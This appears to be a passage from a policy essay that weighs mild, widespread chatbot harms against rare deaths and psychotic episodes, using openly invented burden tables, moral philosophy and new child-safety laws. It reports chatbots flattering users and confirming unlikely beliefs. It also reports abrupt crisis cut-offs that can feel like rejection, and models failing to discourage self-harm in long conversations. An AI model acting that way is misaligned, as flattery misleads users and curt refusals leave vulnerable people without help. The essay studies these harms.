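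The charge that extreme cases distort priorities is also truer of what companies measure than of the rules they follow. Before releasing a chatbot in California, a company that admits children will have to assess the risk of any foreseeable physical harm, but it will have to assess the risk of psychological harm only if that harm is "severe". OpenAI's new published tests for users under 18 cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods. They don't cover dependence or learning, although the company has introduced features for both. A company could follow every rule on flattery and time limits without finding out whether children sleep better or see more of their friends.

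### How the totals might compare

Epidemiologists compare illnesses by the healthy years they cost. They give each condition a weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death) and calculate:

healthy years lost = people affected × weight × duration in years

For a death, the weight is 1 and the duration is how many more years the person would have lived. The table applies this calculation to 100 million chatbot users over one year, and all its inputs are invented.

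| Illustrative harm | People affected | Weight | Years | Healthy years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight effect on mood or sleep | 2,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 20,000 |
| Psychotic episode | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 210 |
| Death | 100 | 1 | 45 | 4,500 |

The slight effects cost more than four times as much as the psychotic episodes and deaths together, which come to 4,710 healthy years. The two totals are equal when this share of users is slightly worse off:

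4,710 ÷ (100,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.47%

At a share above 0.47 percent, the slight effects are the larger burden, but a plausible change to almost any input can reverse that ranking.

| Illustrative change | Slight effects | Psychosis and deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 4,710 |
| Slight effects last one month, not six | 3,300 | 4,710 |
| Their weight is 0.004, not 0.02 | 4,000 | 4,710 |
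| 500 people die, not 100 | 20,000 | 22,710 |
| 10 people die, not 100 | 20,000 | 660 |
| Effects too mild to diagnose get no weight | 0 | 4,710 |

Current evidence can't show which row is closest to the truth. If 2 percent of users got worse by half a standard deviation, the average would shift by only 0.01 standard deviations, too little for the trials so far to detect. Deaths caused by chatbots would be just as hard to detect. At a yearly suicide rate of one in 10,000, about 10,000 of these users would die by suicide in a year anyway, and chance alone could change that number by 200.

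The last row of the table is close to normal practice. Studies of disease burden mostly give weights to conditions that a doctor could diagnose, so someone who is a little lonelier or more tired counts as fully healthy. They also leave out lost learning, which isn't an illness. This method alone would make slight effects count for nothing, even if all 100 million users suffered them.

A weight of 0.02 is also a choice. It implies that living with the effect for 50 years is as bad as losing one year of life. People would disagree about whether slightly worse sleep is that bad, and with two million people affected, that disagreement changes the total by thousands of healthy years.

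A larger burden is not always a higher priority, because some harms are easier to prevent. Suppose one measure would prevent 20 percent of the psychosis and deaths, and another that costs the same would prevent 2 percent of the slight effects. In the original example, the first would save 942 healthy years and the second 400. A company that spent its money on the harms with the largest total burden would choose the less effective measure.

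### Reasons to put extreme cases first

If a chatbot disturbs people's sleep and the developer takes a year to fix the fault, most of them will still recover, but a death can't be reversed. So when a company doesn't yet know how much harm a feature does, it makes sense to guard first against harm it can't undo.

Severe cases are also easier to investigate. After a death, relatives and courts may have months of dated messages between the person and the chatbot, and investigators can look for the point at which a safeguard should have worked. When a user is 2 percent less happy, nobody can say which conversations, if any, were responsible. The burden calculation does not show this difference in evidence. The deaths are known to have happened, although some will have had other causes, while the average slight effect could be zero.

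Some of the victims are children, who can't be expected to judge what a chatbot is doing to them. A society may reasonably accept risks for adults that it wouldn't accept for a 14-year-old, regardless of how many people are harmed.

Investigating a severe case can also reveal a fault that affects everyone. Long conversations preceded several of the best-known deaths and delusions, and Moore and colleagues later found that models more often failed to discourage self-harm as conversations grew longer. Fixing such a fault also helps people whose cases would never have been reported in the news.

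However, a notorious case may result more from unusual circumstances than from a common fault. A company that responds to each case separately can end up banning a list of topics without better understanding what went wrong. Extreme cases are most useful when investigators also check how the same chatbot treats ordinary users.

### Reasons to start with the mild majority

Geoffrey Rose, an epidemiologist who argued for reducing risk across whole populations, used the term "prevention paradox" for the fact that a measure can greatly benefit a population but may offer very little to each person in it. If a change to a chatbot prevented half of the 20,000 healthy years lost to slight effects, the average gain would be about 53 minutes of healthy life per user, and most users would gain nothing. Few would search through their settings for so small a benefit, and journalists could not point to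 anyone whose life the change had saved.

Companies can avoid the paradox by changing a default. If a company stops its chatbot from praising every idea, the change reaches all users at once, including those who would never have asked for it. The company doesn't have to identify who is at risk, which is a great advantage because even hospital records predict suicide poorly.

An optional feature such as Trusted Contact lacks this advantage. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) says that its reporter used ChatGPT but had never been told about the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague who set up a new account wasn't told either. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures.

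But a default's drawbacks also affect everyone. If the same change took the equivalent of an hour of healthy life from each user, perhaps by interrupting their work or making answers less useful, it would do more harm than good. For example, a two-hour limit may help a teenager who chats all evening but frustrate another who is revising for an exam.

Sepe (2026) makes a related objection to New York's law on behalf of a technology trade association, arguing in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* that vague definitions would discourage companies from offering young people beneficial AI. Technology companies have an interest in fewer rules, but Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, an analyst without that interest, also found several of the terms broad or undefined. Quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), she asks "where ordinary conversational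 responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that tells a student "good question" might count as flattering them. If companies respond by blocking minors altogether, the law will prevent some mild harm but also remove any benefits minors were getting from the chatbots.

### Can many small losses outweigh a death?

Comparing 20,000 healthy years with 4,710 assumes that enough slight losses can outweigh a death. Philosophers disagree about whether they can, and better data wouldn't settle the question.

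T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines a technician called Jones trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones however many people are watching. Each viewer would miss only 15 minutes of football, and no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's. Adding the complaints together would be a mistake, because no one suffers the total. On this view, a company shouldn't tolerate a preventable death to spare any number of users a slightly worse mood.

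Alastair Norcross takes the opposite view in *Comparing Harms* (1997), arguing that we already accept such trades. A lower speed limit would save lives, and its main drawback would be that many people arrive a little later. Yet most of us don't think governments are obliged to impose one. If small conveniences for millions can justify some deaths on the roads, it is hard to argue that many small harms can never together outweigh a death.

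Setting a chatbot's defaults is like setting a speed limit, because nobody knows in advance who will be harmed. Each user accepts a tiny risk in return for something useful, which Jones never did. But most drivers know that roads are dangerous, while a child who confides in a chatbot may not know there is a risk. Norcross's comparison therefore seems more convincing for informed adults than for children.

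The dispute matters less for harms in the middle of the severity ladder, because taking them seriously doesn't require a controversial theory. Scanlon allows that serious harms short of death could together count against a death, and a depression that leads someone to lose a job is far more serious than a missed football match. The burden table left such cases out. If 50,000 users, or one in 2,000, had a depressive episode with a weight of 0.4 for half a year, they would lose 10,000 healthy years. In this invented case, that is more than twice the loss from psychosis and deaths. Harm of this kind is rarely dramatic enough for a news report.

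### What crisis safeguards cost

Safeguards against rare events produce false alarms. In *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes a check by the company Slingshot. A language model screened 20,000 conversations with Ash, the company's mental health chatbot, and flagged 800 as high-risk. Ash's own safety software had already flagged 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and judged only 80 to be high-risk, so 77 percent of the flags they checked were false alarms. The share is probably lower across all 800, because the clinicians reviewed only conversations that Ash's software had not flagged. Ash had responded appropriately in 77 of the 80 high-risk conversations.

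Human review reduces false alarms but is hard to provide for everyone. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.35 million of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in February 2026. OpenAI says a "small team" reviews possible alerts to the trusted contacts that users can name, and aims to do so in under an hour. A small team can do this only if few of those 1.35 million people have named a contact or if the threshold for review is much higher than the one used in the estimate.

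Correctly flagging a user as at risk can also do harm if the chatbot then ends the conversation. The Hemingway Report's other invented user, Sarah, tells ChatGPT that she sometimes thinks about hurting herself. The conversation stops and a helpline number appears. She closes the app without calling, and the company records an appropriate response. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the damage from such endings "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They argue that a sudden cut-off can feel like rejection and discourage someone from seeking help again. They present their paper as a set of ideas to test, and their evidence is thin. It includes an anonymous post by a user who felt distressed and isolated after a safety warning interrupted a conversation.

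Ni and Yang propose that a chatbot should instead acknowledge the person's feelings, explain the rule that limits the conversation and offer several safe options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. Parts of this approach might conflict with the new rules on everyday design. For example, they suggest that the chatbot invite the user to "take this step together", but New York's law forbids a chatbot from implying a personal relationship with a minor. Warmth could make a crisis conversation safer but also make the user more attached to the chatbot.

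New York's law also restricts memory in a way that could make crises harder to detect. It bars a companion chatbot from using what a minor told it about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. Read literally, the rule seems to prevent the chatbot from connecting a remark about poor sleep on Monday with one about hopelessness on Friday. California's law avoids this problem by exempting information necessary for the child's safety.

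Some people will say less if they expect an alert. Under Adam's Law, a company must tell children with linked accounts that it may notify a parent. The warning is fair to the child, and the law makes an exception if telling a parent would put the child at risk of serious harm. Still, a teenager who dreads a parent's reaction may stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one that sends no alerts.

Adults may avoid alerts for a different reason. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they burden others, and that those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to sign up for Trusted Contact. But members of peer support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside had asked for a feature like it. Those members had already opened up to someone, so the feature may be most popular among people who are already less isolated.

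The standard response is to display a crisis line, but Insel finds little data to suggest that this is effective. In the only study of uptake he cites, about a third of users said they would follow through, but nobody verified how many called. A company that counts how often it displays a helpline number can't tell from that count whether anyone got help.

### Benefits that a count of harms leaves out

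The burden calculation included only harm, but many people use chatbots because they find them helpful. Insel cites a RAND study in which 13.1 percent of young people had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 92.7 percent of those users found the advice at least somewhat helpful. He also gives an estimate that about a fifth of ChatGPT's weekly users seek psychological support.

If a fifth of the 100 million users in the example sought support, and one in ten of them felt slightly better for half a year, they would gain 20,000 healthy years (2,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.5). That would cancel the loss from slight effects. Similarly, if conversations with chatbots led to 100 suicides and prevented 100 others, the total number of suicides would not change.

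However, people can feel helped by a chatbot without getting better. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted a sycophantic chatbot more, even though it made them less willing to repair a relationship. Insel himself calls the evidence on effectiveness thin. A chatbot might also comfort someone just enough that they put off seeing a doctor.

A chatbot's benefits don't excuse a fault that its developer could fix. Comparing chatbots with no chatbots helps decide whether people should have them at all, but a developer choosing between two designs should compare those designs. If a safer version would still save the 100 people the chatbot saved, and also some of the 100 who died, the equal numbers don't justify keeping the current version. For the same reason, developers should have to show that a safeguard that cuts off conversations prevents more harm than it causes.

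### Dividing effort without knowing the totals

A company can make several sensible decisions without knowing whether 0.2 or 2 percent of its users are slightly worse off.

Every chatbot that people can confide in should respond safely to someone who is suicidal, whatever the user's age and however rare such conversations are. This is a minimum standard, so it doesn't have to compete with other projects for money. The company should judge any further safeguard by what it achieves. Another layer of detection that mainly adds false alarms may be less useful than helping users reach a person. Insel suggests direct transfers to crisis services and staff who book appointments, and a company could test these by counting how many people speak to someone.

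The next priority should be faults that could plausibly cause both mild and severe harm. Fixing them is worthwhile whether mild or severe harm has the larger total, so Scanlon and Norcross would largely agree on this priority. The best candidate is chatbots' tendency to confirm unlikely beliefs, which is a precursor to delusions and may also mislead healthy users.

Changes that are likely to help only with mild harm, such as break reminders, are usually cheap, so companies should try them without waiting for a full estimate of the burden. They should test each change on a random group of users first and measure both the benefits and the drawbacks. If a reminder annoys users without improving their sleep, the company can drop it. A company couldn't drop a crisis safeguard on the same basis, because a trial would include too few crises to show that the safeguard didn't work.

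The ranking depends most on how many people suffer slight and moderate effects and how long these last, so researchers should measure both. Under Adam's Law, 17-year-olds in California will have time limits by default from July 2027, while 18-year-olds generally won't. Researchers could survey both groups about sleep, mood, friendships and schoolwork before and after that date. If the younger group improved relative to the older one, the limits would probably be the cause, and the size of the improvement would give a first estimate of how much harm long sessions had been doing.
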